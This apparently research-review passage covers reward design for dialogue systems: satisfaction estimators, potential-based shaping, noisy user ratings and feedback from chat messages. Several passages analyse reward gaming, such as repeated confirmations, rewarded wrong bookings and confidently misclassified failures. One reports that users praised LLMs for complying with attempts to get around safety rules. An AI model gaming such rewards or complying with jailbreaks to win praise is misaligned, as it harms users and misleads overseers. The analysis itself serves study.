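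The trial also suggests that a developer who can get a rating from every caller doesn't need an estimator, at least for a task this simple. The estimator's advantage is that 200 annotated calls were enough for several domains, after which no caller had to rate anything.

In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker used a cruder version of the reward for the bus service itself. Their policy received 20 points if the final IQ was at least 4, and otherwise only the turn penalty. In simulation, it succeeded in 56.3 per cent of dialogues, compared with 45.4 per cent for a policy trained on success, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The average estimated IQ was 2.0 compared with 1.5, both far below the 4 needed for the 20 points.

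### Neural estimators

The support vector machine relied on hand-made counts and averages to represent the history of a call. Ultes's 2020 estimator instead learns which parts of the history matter. It is a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the sequence of exchanges forwards and backwards, with an attention mechanism that weights some exchanges more than others. When no call was split between training and test data, it scored 0.54, or 0.94 if neighbouring ratings count as correct, compared with 0.44 and 0.86 for the support vector machine.

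The policies improved much less. Averaged over five domains in simulation, success at a 15 per cent error rate was 92 per cent with the success reward, 89 per cent with the old estimator and 91 per cent with the new one. At a 30 per cent error rate, the figures were 83, 81 and 82 per cent. The new estimator did lead to shorter dialogues in noise, averaging 7.7 turns compared with 8.2 for either of the other rewards. Policy training averages over many dialogues, so it may tolerate a fairly inaccurate estimator if its errors are mostly random.

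The old estimator also reduced success less in these experiments than in the 2017 study. For Cambridge restaurants at 30 per cent errors, success fell from 94 to 92 per cent, compared with 84 to 76 in 2017. For Cambridge hotels at 15 per cent errors, it fell from 96 to 89, compared with 79 to 66. The policies trained on success also did better than in 2017, so something other than the reward must have changed between the two sets of simulations. Ultes ran no new trial with people.

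Both of these estimators need data from the speech recogniser, which a text chatbot doesn't have and commercial recognisers often don't provide. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Lina Rojas-Barahona of Orange Labs predicted IQ from the words alone. Her network combines the words of each turn into a single representation, then processes the turns in order. Trained on 400 annotated bus calls, it scored 0.55. Larger pre-trained language models of the time did worse, scoring between 0.35 and 0.47. Some calls ran to 200 turns, more than these models could process in the available memory, and 400 calls was very little data for networks of that size.

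Rojas-Barahona then used the network as the reward for training bus-service policies, in simulation and without recognition errors. With four search constraints, the policies trained on IQ and on success both succeeded in 99 per cent of dialogues. With six, the IQ policy succeeded in 97 per cent and the success policy in only 81 per cent, and the IQ policy took about two fewer turns. One possible reason for the gap is that a five-step rating still distinguishes bad dialogues from terrible ones, while a success reward treats all failures of the same length alike, which makes it harder to learn from early in training.

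The same network performed badly when Rojas-Barahona applied it to Cambridge restaurants. Success averaged 44 per cent and varied widely between runs, compared with 99 per cent for the success reward. An estimator trained on the words of bus enquiries apparently doesn't work for conversations about restaurants, even though the older estimators, whose features ignored the words, transferred successfully.

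### Language models as judges of satisfaction

An estimator can use words without being tied to a single service if it is also given a description of the task. Feng, Jiao and colleagues, in *Schema-guided User Satisfaction Modeling for Task-oriented Dialogues*, gave BERT, a pre-trained language model, both the conversation and short descriptions of what a user might specify, such as a restaurant's city or price range. Their system estimates how far the conversation has met each of these requirements, weights them by importance, and predicts whether the user is dissatisfied, neutral or satisfied. The IQ approach, by contrast, uses no information about the task.

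On four collections of dialogues, the system chose the right category between 52 and 65 per cent of the time. The best earlier method scored between 50 and 62 per cent, and always choosing the most common category would score roughly 40 to 50. Feng and colleagues built the system to evaluate dialogues. As a reward, it would be fairly coarse, with only three levels, and often wrong, but a developer could see which requirement had lowered the score.

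Larger language models can rate a conversation without being trained on satisfaction labels. The two models that supplied the reward in Suh and colleagues' experiment did this, although they were also given the user's goal, which the IQ estimators are not. Because people judged the trained assistants, the experiment avoids the circularity of the IQ simulations. But it was designed to test simulators, and all the assistants received the same kind of reward, so it doesn't show how a different reward would have performed.

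## Turning one score per dialogue into a reward for each turn

Like a success reward given at the end, a rating of a whole dialogue doesn't show which of the policy's actions helped. Separating the good actions from the bad takes many dialogues, which in this case someone has to rate. Ultes and colleagues used only the last rating from their estimator as the reward, although it can rate a call after every turn.

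A designer could add small rewards during the dialogue, such as two points whenever the caller confirms a detail. Even with a penalty of one point per turn, the system gains a point each time it asks the caller to confirm the same detail again, so the policy may learn to keep asking.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. It starts from a potential, Φ(s), which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. When the dialogue moves from state s to state s′, the policy receives its usual reward plus

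F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A natural choice of potential is the value function V, the expected return from each state, which makes the extra reward γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a restaurant call passes through four states with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The value rises when the system learns the type of food, falls slightly when it mishears the area, and rises again when the caller gets a phone number. With γ at 1, the three turns earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. Together with the initial 0.2, they add up to 0.9, the value of the last state. The 0.5 and the 0.4 cancel out because each is added when the dialogue enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. In general, for a dialogue of T turns, the extra rewards add up to

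Σₜ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy can't influence this amount, because the dialogue is already in s₀ when the policy takes its first action. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same reasoning applies from any later state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the result as Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q′ is the best achievable return with the extra reward. Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action available in a state doesn't change how the actions rank.

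The system no longer benefits from repeating confirmations. It gains the difference in potential when a detail goes from unconfirmed to confirmed, and it would have to lose that gain before it could receive it again. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), single steps around such a loop can still earn positive rewards, but the loop as a whole never yields a net gain relative to the original objective. Apart from rescaling the reward, adding differences in potential is also the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the task's own rewards and transitions are.

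The condition on final states matters for dialogues because they all end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. If a call that ends in a booking keeps a potential of 0.9 and a call that ends without one keeps 0.1, the policy gets up to 0.8 extra for booking, regardless of the original reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps such potentials to speed up learning, even though the best policy may change.

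Shaping helps by speeding up learning. With a perfect potential, the best action in each state would have an expected immediate reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the policy could choose well by looking only one turn ahead. A poor potential can slow learning, but in principle it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Two ways of dividing up a rating

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, used this idea to turn ratings of whole dialogues into a reward for every turn. Their first algorithm, which they call reward shaping, works as follows:

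1. It treats the rating P of each dialogue as the return from the first turn. For a later turn t, it sets the return to P/γᵗ, so that discounting it back to the start gives P again. Raters already tend to mark long calls down, and this prevents the discount from penalising length a second time.
2. It averages these returns for each combination of state and action, which gives a first estimate of Q and a first policy.
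3. It estimates the value V of each state under that policy, and sets the reward for moving from s to s′ to γV(s′) − V(s). The first turn also receives V(s₀).
4. It recalculates Q with these rewards, updates the policy, and repeats from step 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 4 can also use recorded dialogues that nobody rated. The potential is the only source of reward here. The V(s₀) added in the first turn cancels the −V(s₀) in the sum, so a whole dialogue's return is γᵀV(s_T). El Asri and colleagues admit that this return depends only on the final state, and that the best policy would therefore be random. They consider this manageable if the final state is a good indicator of how the dialogue went.

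A policy can learn to reach the better endings, and the turn rewards can help it learn faster which endings those are. But two calls of the same length that reach the same ending always get the same return, however differently the system treated the caller, so the turn rewards can't preserve anything in the ratings that the final state doesn't show.

The second algorithm, distance minimisation, skips the values and gives each type of transition between states its own reward. It chooses the rewards so that their discounted sum over each dialogue, r(D), is as close as possible to the rating P(D), by minimising

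Σ_D (r(D) − P(D))²

For example, suppose γ is 1 and there are three types of transition, a, b and c. A dialogue with a and b is rated 0.6, one with a and c is rated −0.4, and one with all three is rated 0.1. The only rewards that fit are 0.1 for a, 0.5 for b and −0.5 for c. Unlike reward shaping, this method can give different returns to dialogues that end in the same state.

If two transitions, a and b, always occur together, the ratings determine the sum of their rewards but not how to divide it between them. El Asri and colleagues met this problem in their own data and used regularisation, which penalises large rewards and so picks one of the many solutions that fit. This makes the calculation possible, but it can't show which of the two transitions the callers liked.

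### The test on 740 calls

El Asri and colleagues tested both algorithms on calls to an automated service that booked technician visits for people with faulty landlines. At each of eight decision points, the system chose only whether to speak in a neutral, calm or dynamic style. They note that an expert couldn't have demonstrated the right choices, because nobody knows in advance which style is better, but callers can still say how a call went. Callers filled in a questionnaire, and their overall ratings ran from −1 to 1.

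The algorithms fitted rewards to 540 calls and predicted the ratings of the other 200. The average error was 0.31 for reward shaping and 0.29 for distance minimisation, both about 15 per cent of the scale. El Asri and colleagues don't report the error of a simple baseline, such as giving every call the average rating, so it is hard to tell how much the algorithms had learned.

They also replaced the ratings with a score calculated from the calls themselves:

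Score = 2 × completion − 0.03 × time-outs − 0.05 × rejections − 0.01 × turns

A time-out is a turn in which the caller says nothing, and a rejection is one in which the speech recogniser gives up. The errors fell to 0.03 for reward shaping and 0.07 for distance minimisation. The same features determine this score and describe the states, so the states contained all the information the algorithms needed. Most of the error on real ratings therefore probably comes from noise in the ratings and from things the states leave out, rather than from how the algorithms divide a score among turns.

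The system's state left out, among other things, whether callers got the appointment they wanted. Each caller had a particular appointment to book, but some accepted a different one. The researchers counted these calls as failures and the callers rated them poorly, but the system recorded only that it had booked an appointment. Calls that booked the right appointment and calls that booked the wrong one therefore ended in the same state, whose value was an average over both.

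Suppose 80 per cent of bookings are right and get a rating of 0.8, and the rest are wrong and get −0.7. Giving every booking the average of 0.5 underrates the right ones by 0.3 and overrates the wrong ones by 1.2. El Asri and colleagues saw both errors, and in one case a call with a very negative rating received a positive return. Training on this reward would do little to teach a policy to check that a date suits the caller, because talking someone into the wrong appointment would receive the same reward.

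Calls where the caller hung up caused a similar problem. At first both algorithms got all of them wrong, so El Asri and colleagues added a separate final state for hanging up. This works if hanging up always means failure, as it did for appointments. But someone who calls an airline to compare prices may hang up because they have heard enough, and the system can't distinguish this from giving up.

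### Correcting for what the system can't see

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2014), in *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, proposed a remedy for the unwanted appointments. In a corpus where the researchers set the tasks, they know which calls succeeded. The method splits each ambiguous final state into one for success and one for failure, fits a reward to the enlarged set of states, and learns a policy from it. It also does the same with the original states. The difference between the two sets of Q-values then corrects the original reward, R_RS:

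R(s, a, s′) = R_RS(s, s′) + Q_split(s, a) − Q_RS(s, a)

If accepting a date without confirming it often leads to the wrong appointment, Q_split for that action will tend to be lower than Q_RS, so the correction lowers the action's reward. A live system can use the corrected reward without knowing whether a call succeeded, because the correction depends only on the state and the action.

El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated calls to a restaurant service, measuring how closely each reward's ranking of the dialogues matched the ranking by true score. With 1,300 training dialogues, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the correction and 0.85 without it, where 1 means identical order. The correction helped only with more than 300 training dialogues. The gain was small, and they didn't test the correction on the appointment calls that had exposed the problem or train a policy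 with it to see whether the policy behaved better.

### Policies trained on the divided ratings

The 2012 paper trained no policies either. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, did so with a simulated restaurant service that had to learn three details from the user. A formula scored each dialogue:

Score = 0.25 × right − 0.75 × wrong − 3 × empty − 0.015 × turns

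Here right, wrong and empty are the numbers of details that the system filled in correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Getting a detail wrong instead of right lowers the score by one point, as much as 67 extra turns would. El Asri and colleagues used three different rewards to train policies on the same recorded dialogues, and tested each policy on 200 new dialogues. The table gives average scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and its last two columns describe the policies trained on 600 dialogues.

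| Reward | Score after 600 dialogues | Score after 2,300 dialogues | Turns | Details confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Distance minimisation | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Exact score at the end | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.04 ± 0.11 | 8.6 | 0.8 |

The policy trained with reward shaping learned to confirm every detail. None of the policies left any detail empty, so the formula implies that this policy got about 0.45 details wrong per dialogue, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained on the exact score. This reduction far outweighed the three extra turns it took.

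The exact score contains no estimation error, so with enough data it should train a policy at least as good as the others. But it arrives only at the end of a dialogue, and 2,300 dialogues weren't enough to overcome this disadvantage. The confidence intervals overlap, though, so the advantage of turn rewards could be due to chance. A reward that predicts scores more accurately also doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Distance minimisation ranked dialogues slightly more accurately than reward shaping (0.84 compared with 0.81), but its policy had the lower average score.

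The same group later developed distance minimisation further in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016). The paper proved that the squared error of the fitted reward shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features that describe a state and n is the number of scored dialogues. The proof assumes that a score is the sum of rewards for the states visited, plus noise that averages out to zero. Unwanted appointments can break this assumption, because a new policy may cause more of them while passing through the same recorded states.

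The dialogues can come from any policy, good or bad, so developers can have existing logs rated. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, tested this kind of method on randomly generated decision problems. Two algorithms that learn from demonstrations instead of scores matched it only if the demonstrator acted optimally in enough states. With 300 recordings, the threshold was about 40 per cent of states for one algorithm and 60 per cent for the other. With 500, these figures rose to 55 and 80 per cent. They also found the method robust to experts' scoring errors.

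El Asri and colleagues then returned to booking appointments, using 1,734 dialogues between real users and an appointment system, with ratings from 1 to 10. They built a model that predicts the rating from the number of turns, speech recognition problems and task completion, and used it to score simulated dialogues. They fitted a reward to 1,500 of the simulated dialogues and trained a policy on that reward. The policy's average predicted rating was 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy that confirmed everything it heard. Dialogues shortened from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but task completion, which measured how well the agreed time suited both sides, fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

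El Asri and colleagues regard this as a better compromise between speed and completion. It is uncertain whether callers would agree, since the ratings come from the same model that supplied the training scores. The states also record the system's preference for a time slot but not the caller's. The simulated callers guarded against unwanted slots by accepting only their five favourites out of 30, but real callers evidently don't do this.

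### A neural network as the potential

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, kept the standard reward of 20 points for success minus one per turn, and added shaping to it. Their potential came from a recurrent neural network, which reads a dialogue turn by turn and keeps a memory of what came before. At each turn, the network receives the belief state, the latest acts of user and system, and the turn number, and outputs a number rₜ. Training makes these numbers add up to the return R of the whole dialogue by minimising

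(R − Σₜ rₜ)²

The training dialogues came from a user simulator, so the returns were known exactly. Once trained, the network doesn't need the user's goal, although someone or something must still judge whether a dialogue succeeded to assign the success reward.

Su and colleagues use the network's output at each turn as the potential. When γ is 1, the shaping reward is the change in output from one turn to the next, so outputs of 2, 5 and 4 give shaping rewards of 3 and −1. The outputs are a slightly odd choice of potential, because numbers that add up to the return resemble rewards more than values. The guarantee holds even for a poorly chosen potential, as long as the final potential is zero, but Su and colleagues don't mention setting it to zero.

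Su and colleagues trained policies for Cambridge restaurants with simulated users and a 15 per cent error rate, and averaged the results over ten policies. During the first 1,000 dialogues, policies with network shaping learned faster than those with the standard reward alone or with a hand-written shaping reward, which required knowledge of the user's task. With callers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, shaping again sped up learning early in the 400 training dialogues, averaged over three policies for each reward. They present these results only as curves and don't say how many dialogues shaping saved.

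Su and colleagues contrast their method with that of El Asri and colleagues, which they say changes the best policy. El Asri and colleagues had said in 2013 that their rewards leave it unchanged. Whether the best policy changes depends on which reward is used for comparison. Reward shaping from ratings has the same best policy as a single reward at the end equal to the value of the final state, but not necessarily the same one as a final reward equal to each caller's own rating. The 2014 correction can change the best policy in either case because it depends on the action. An error in a potential like Su and colleagues' should therefore mainly slow training, while an error in a reward made entirely from ratings, such as the credit for unwanted appointments, can remain in the finished policy's behaviour.

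In a later review of this work, *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, Su, Gašić and Young (2018) object that these methods assume accurate annotations, which are hard to obtain in practice. The network in the 2015 experiments needed no human ratings because it learned from a simulator. Its best version predicted returns about as well after training on 1,000 dialogues as on 18,000, and people could label 1,000 dialogues by hand if no simulator were available.

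## The cost and noise of asking users for ratings

People who phone a service for information often hang up as soon as they have it, so they don't answer a question at the end of the call. According to Su and colleagues, paid subjects are easier to question, but they forget parts of their task and worry that their answers will affect their pay.

### What wrong ratings do to a policy

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues trained a policy using only callers' own reports. Over 24 days, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,960 calls to a service covering about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. Each caller had a set task, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, then getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end, the caller pressed 1 for success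 or 0 for failure, and the policy got the standard reward's 20 points only if the caller pressed 1.

The policy began by acting at random. After 680 calls it did about as well as a policy trained on a simulator. With further training, its success rate rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls instead of improving steadily. Halfway through the trial, callers' reports stopped matching the record of which tasks were complete. Speech recognition was worse in the later calls, which explains some of the drop in success but not this mismatch. The table shows how callers rated three policies.

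| Policy | Tasks completed | Complete calls rated a success | Incomplete calls rated a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning during the trial | 54% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on a simulator | 64% | 94% | 68% |

When a call fails but the system has behaved sensibly, callers tend to report success, because the failure is less obvious than when the system behaves absurdly.

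Averaging over many calls removes random errors from the ratings, but not callers' tendency to say yes. At the rates in the middle row, a complete call earns 20 × 0.94 = 18.8 points on average, before the turn penalty, and an incomplete one earns 20 × 0.57 = 11.4. Completing the task is therefore worth 7.4 points instead of 20, and an extra turn increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of completion by about 14 percentage points, rather than 5. The same calculation gives 10.8 points for the random policy and 5.2 for the one trained on a simulator, so the reward for completing the task shrinks as policies improve.

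Some of these ratings are fair, though, since the incomplete calls include ones like the Cote call, which failed only because the caller was forgetful. The 57 per cent therefore overstates how often callers misjudge the system.

Gašić and colleagues also used simulated users to compare the effects of wrong rewards and misunderstood speech. Garbling up to half of what the user said reduced success only slightly, while giving the wrong reward 30 per cent of the time reduced it much more. A policy can deal with a misheard word by asking again, but it has no way to check whether a reward is correct.

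### Keeping only the ratings that agree

Researchers who assign tasks to callers can use those tasks to check the callers' reports of whether a call succeeded. Gašić and colleagues found that the report matched the record in 1,362 of 1,952 recorded calls. They trained one policy on all the calls and another on only the matching ones. The second policy did better in simulation, despite having 30 per cent less data.

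Two years later, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, applied this filter during live training. After each call, a program compared what the system had said with the caller's task to check whether the task was complete. The policy learned from the call only if the caller's report of success or failure matched the program's result. Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed.

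This time learning was smooth. After training on 1,000 calls, the policy succeeded in 96.8 per cent of 410 test calls. A policy trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues succeeded in 93.5 per cent, and one trained on 100,000 in 91.2 per cent, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the simulator. The filter may not be the only reason learning was smooth, because the new system also described each situation with more than 100 features instead of four and explored new actions differently.

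The filter wastes paid calls. It discarded 15 per cent of them in 2013, and Su and colleagues needed about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones in the 2016 Cambridge restaurant trial. It also removes incomplete calls more often than complete ones. At the 2011 rates, it removes 57 per cent of incomplete calls and only 6 per cent of complete ones, so a policy that completes 54 per cent of its tasks appears to complete 72 per cent. Many of the discarded calls are failures that the caller didn't notice, and the policy can't learn from them. The filter would also discard the Cote call, although the system did nothing wrong in it.

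And because it relies on objective success, the filter can make paid trials more reliable but is no help on a public service.

### Predicting success from simulated calls

In *Learning from Real Users*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) wanted a reward that didn't require knowing the caller's goal or asking for the caller's opinion. In their experience, paid subjects did not follow the task exactly at least 20 per cent of the time. They trained a recurrent neural network, like the one they used for reward shaping, to classify finished calls as successful or unsuccessful.

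The network receives the same kinds of input at each turn, 617 numbers in all, most of which represent the belief state. But it gives only one output, after the last turn, which is the probability that the dialogue succeeded. If that probability is above 0.5, the policy gets the 20 points.

The training labels recorded objective success in simulated calls. Simulated users ask for everything on their list, which paid subjects often don't, so meeting a simulated user's goal is the same as supplying everything the user asked for. Nobody knows the user's goal in a real call, but Su and colleagues expected a network trained on simulated calls to recognise when the system had supplied everything the user asked for. Such a network should count the Cote call as a success.

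Networks trained on 18,000 simulated calls classified over 93 per cent of new simulated calls correctly, and accuracy stayed reasonably high with only 1,000 training calls. Su and colleagues then trained three policies on the network's judgements and three with the agreement filter, using 500 calls for each policy. The filter needed about 850 calls to yield 500, while the network could use every call.

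In 600 further calls, callers reported success 89.5 per cent of the time with the network's policies and 84.9 per cent with the filter's. They rated dialogue quality at 3.94 and 3.77, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap in success is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But even a tie would be a good result for the network, because the filter used both the callers' reports and their goals.

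Training each policy with the network thus took about 350 fewer calls and no user ratings. But the network needed a simulator, and Gašić and colleagues had spent several person-years on theirs. Simulated failures can also differ from real ones. In a later comparison, Su and colleagues found that most failed simulated calls ran to the limit of 30 turns, while real callers gave up whenever they lost patience. A network trained on the simulated calls could learn that failed calls are long, and then rate a call as successful even though the caller gave up after four turns.

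The 617 numbers also limit the network to one service, because they include a probability for every type of food and every area. Su and colleagues replaced each set of probabilities with a single number for how uncertain the system was. This reduced the input to 74 numbers, which can also describe calls about other subjects, and made the network only slightly less accurate.

### Asking only when the prediction is uncertain

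In 2016, Su and colleagues trained the success model on real callers' answers while the policy was learning, which removed the need for a simulator. After each call, the system predicts whether the call succeeded and asks the caller only if the prediction is uncertain.

The prediction model needs an input of fixed size, but calls vary in length. An encoder network therefore turns each call into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. It reads the 74 numbers for each turn forwards and backwards, produces 64 numbers per turn, and averages them over the call. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original turns from this average alone. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible by minimising

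Σₜ ‖fₜ − f′ₜ‖²

where fₜ is the original description of turn t and f′ₜ is the reconstruction. This needs no ratings, so Su and colleagues could use 8,565 calls from earlier trials. When they plotted the embeddings of other calls, the long failures lay close together, but many shorter failures were scattered among the successes.

The success model is a Gaussian-process classifier. It gives each call d a hidden score, with higher scores meaning that success is more likely, and assumes that similar calls have similar scores. A kernel function specifies how closely the scores of two calls are related:

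k(d, d′) = s² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term shrinks as the distance between the two embeddings grows. It falls to 61 per cent of its maximum at a distance of l and to about 1 per cent at 3l. One caller's answer therefore provides a lot of information about very similar calls but almost none about very different ones.

The last term, σₙ², represents noise and, in a standard Gaussian process, applies only when a call is compared with itself. It allows two almost identical calls to receive different ratings. Without it, the model would have to treat every careless answer as a real difference between calls. The algorithm fits s, l and σₙ to the ratings collected so far.

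For a new call, the classifier gives the hidden score a mean μ and a variance σ², which is large if callers have rated few similar calls. The predicted probability of success is

P = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The system asks the caller only if P lies between 0.15 and 0.85.

Suppose the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. Then P = Φ(1.5 / √1.5) = Φ(1.22) = 0.89, and the system doesn't ask for a rating. With the same mean and a variance of 3, P = Φ(1.5 / 2) = Φ(0.75) = 0.77, and the system asks. The two calls look equally promising, but there is less evidence about the second. At the start of training, the range of P in which the system asks runs from 0 to 1, so it asks every user. The range narrows over the first 50 calls.

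If the system asks the user for a rating, it uses the answer as the policy's reward and adds it to the classifier's data. Otherwise, the classifier's prediction decides whether the policy gets the 20 points. The noise term makes these predictions more robust, but the system still uses a careless answer unchanged as the policy's reward.

Su and colleagues compared this method with three others on the Cambridge restaurant service, training three policies with each. The table gives the percentage of callers who reported success at two stages of training, with standard errors.

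| Source of the reward | Ratings requested per policy | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | about 700 for 500 usable calls | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | none | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| Every caller's report | 850 in 850 calls | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Asking when uncertain | about 150 in 850 calls | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

Asking for ratings only when the reward model was uncertain took less than a fifth as many ratings as asking every caller. The two methods did not differ significantly in success rate between calls 400 and 500, but the selective one was significantly better after that. Su and colleagues attribute this advantage to the noise term. However, the success rates come from callers' answers to the same question that gives an unreliable reward, which weakens the evidence. The paper doesn't report how many tasks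 these policies completed.

The researchers also recorded callers' opinions of the calls that the system hadn't asked about, so they could check the classifier's predictions. There were 2,096 such calls across the three policies. The classifier correctly identified nearly all of the 1,892 that callers considered successful, but only 52 per cent of the 204 that they considered failures. It therefore gave about 98 failed calls the full 20 points.

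The classifier was confident about every one of these mistakes, since the system would otherwise have asked for a rating, so the rule can't uncover them. If a policy learns to do something that disappoints callers in calls that otherwise look successful, it can keep being rewarded for it. Asking a few callers at random as well would reveal some of these mistakes but add a few requests. In this trial, these mistakes made up under 5 per cent of the calls where the system didn't ask, which may be why the policies did well anyway.

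Su and colleagues later found that an embedding trained on simulated calls with success labels led to slightly faster learning than one trained without labels, but after 300 calls the policies were about equally good. The unlabelled version is therefore usually the better choice if the developer has enough recorded calls to train it.

### How many labels each method needs

The IQ estimator of Ultes and colleagues needed only 200 annotated calls to work across several domains. They compare this with the roughly 1,000 calls a neural network typically needs to estimate success, but acknowledge that each IQ label takes more work to produce. Three annotators rated every turn, so the 200 calls required 14,655 judgements, whereas a success estimator needs one yes-or-no label per call.

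Selective asking needs even fewer labels, about 150 key presses per policy, and no annotators. But it also needs the 8,565 earlier calls used for the embedding. A company that has run a phone line for a year probably has that many recordings, but a new service has none and might do better with an estimator from another domain. The choice also depends on what the developer wants to reward, since the IQ labels measure how well the conversation went and the other labels measure whether it succeeded.

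### Reading feedback from follow-up messages

Gašić and colleagues also suggested looking at what users do next, such as making a reservation or hanging up, instead of asking them for ratings. People who use chat assistants often write what was wrong with the last answer. Developers can collect these messages without interrupting anyone, as they can with the thumbs and hearts that some assistants offer.

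Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' messages from two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly from people trying out and comparing models. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The labels for feedback were praise, a rephrased request, a complaint with a correction, a complaint without one, and a request for clarification. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

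The feedback was hard to detect automatically. Given whole conversations and asked to label each message, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Human annotators agreed fairly well on the same question, so the model caused much of this noise, not the users. Newer models may well do better.

Praise is an especially risky reward. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A policy rewarded for praise would learn to comply with such requests. Politeness causes a milder version of the problem. The Cote caller, for example, ended an incomplete call with "Thanks for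 the help, goodbye."

The training results were mixed. One method raised the probability of replies that users had praised and lowered the probability of replies they had complained about. With feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it left the small model Vicuna-7B at 6.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, and lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on MT-Bench.

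Liu and colleagues also used the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised reply to address the complaint, then trained the small models to imitate the new versions. Compared with training on replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch to the same requests, this raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. WildBench scores may have fallen because its requests are long and precise, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow instructions less closely.

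Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to the evaluation. They took correct answers to 500 difficult questions and introduced four kinds of error, one at a time. In one example, they removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so that it would delete every user. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a message explaining the fix. The larger model repaired 96 per cent of the answers with the message and 86 per cent without it, while the smaller one repaired 78 per cent with it and 43 per cent without.

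The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the repair rate from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller. They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision in 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it favoured improvements in style, and that language models are worse at judging answers they couldn't have corrected themselves.

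If this is right, a reward from a language-model judge will often miss the improvements that users ask for. But the results from real conversations are weaker than those from the planted errors. A language model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real complaints it agreed only slightly with a human check (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). A revision written in response to a complaint is also likely to appear to address that complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't test this, so their findings don't overturn Liu and colleagues' disappointing training results.

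Even a genuine complaint may be a poor guide to what other people want. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort the genuine complaints, and it classified only 48 per cent as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A person who checked a sample agreed with 86 per cent of the classifications. A developer who skips this sorting would penalise many replies that would have satisfied most users.

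Turning a complaint into a reward of 0 or 20 points also discards most of the information in it, because the reward indicates only that something was wrong. In a smaller test with planted errors, the smaller model repaired 49 per cent of answers without help, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what the problem was, and 81 per cent when told how to fix it.

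## Inferring a reward from expert demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from recordings of skilled human operators. Nobody has to rate these recordings, and they show what to do in every situation the operators met, whereas a complaint shows that a reply was wrong and only sometimes how to fix it.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

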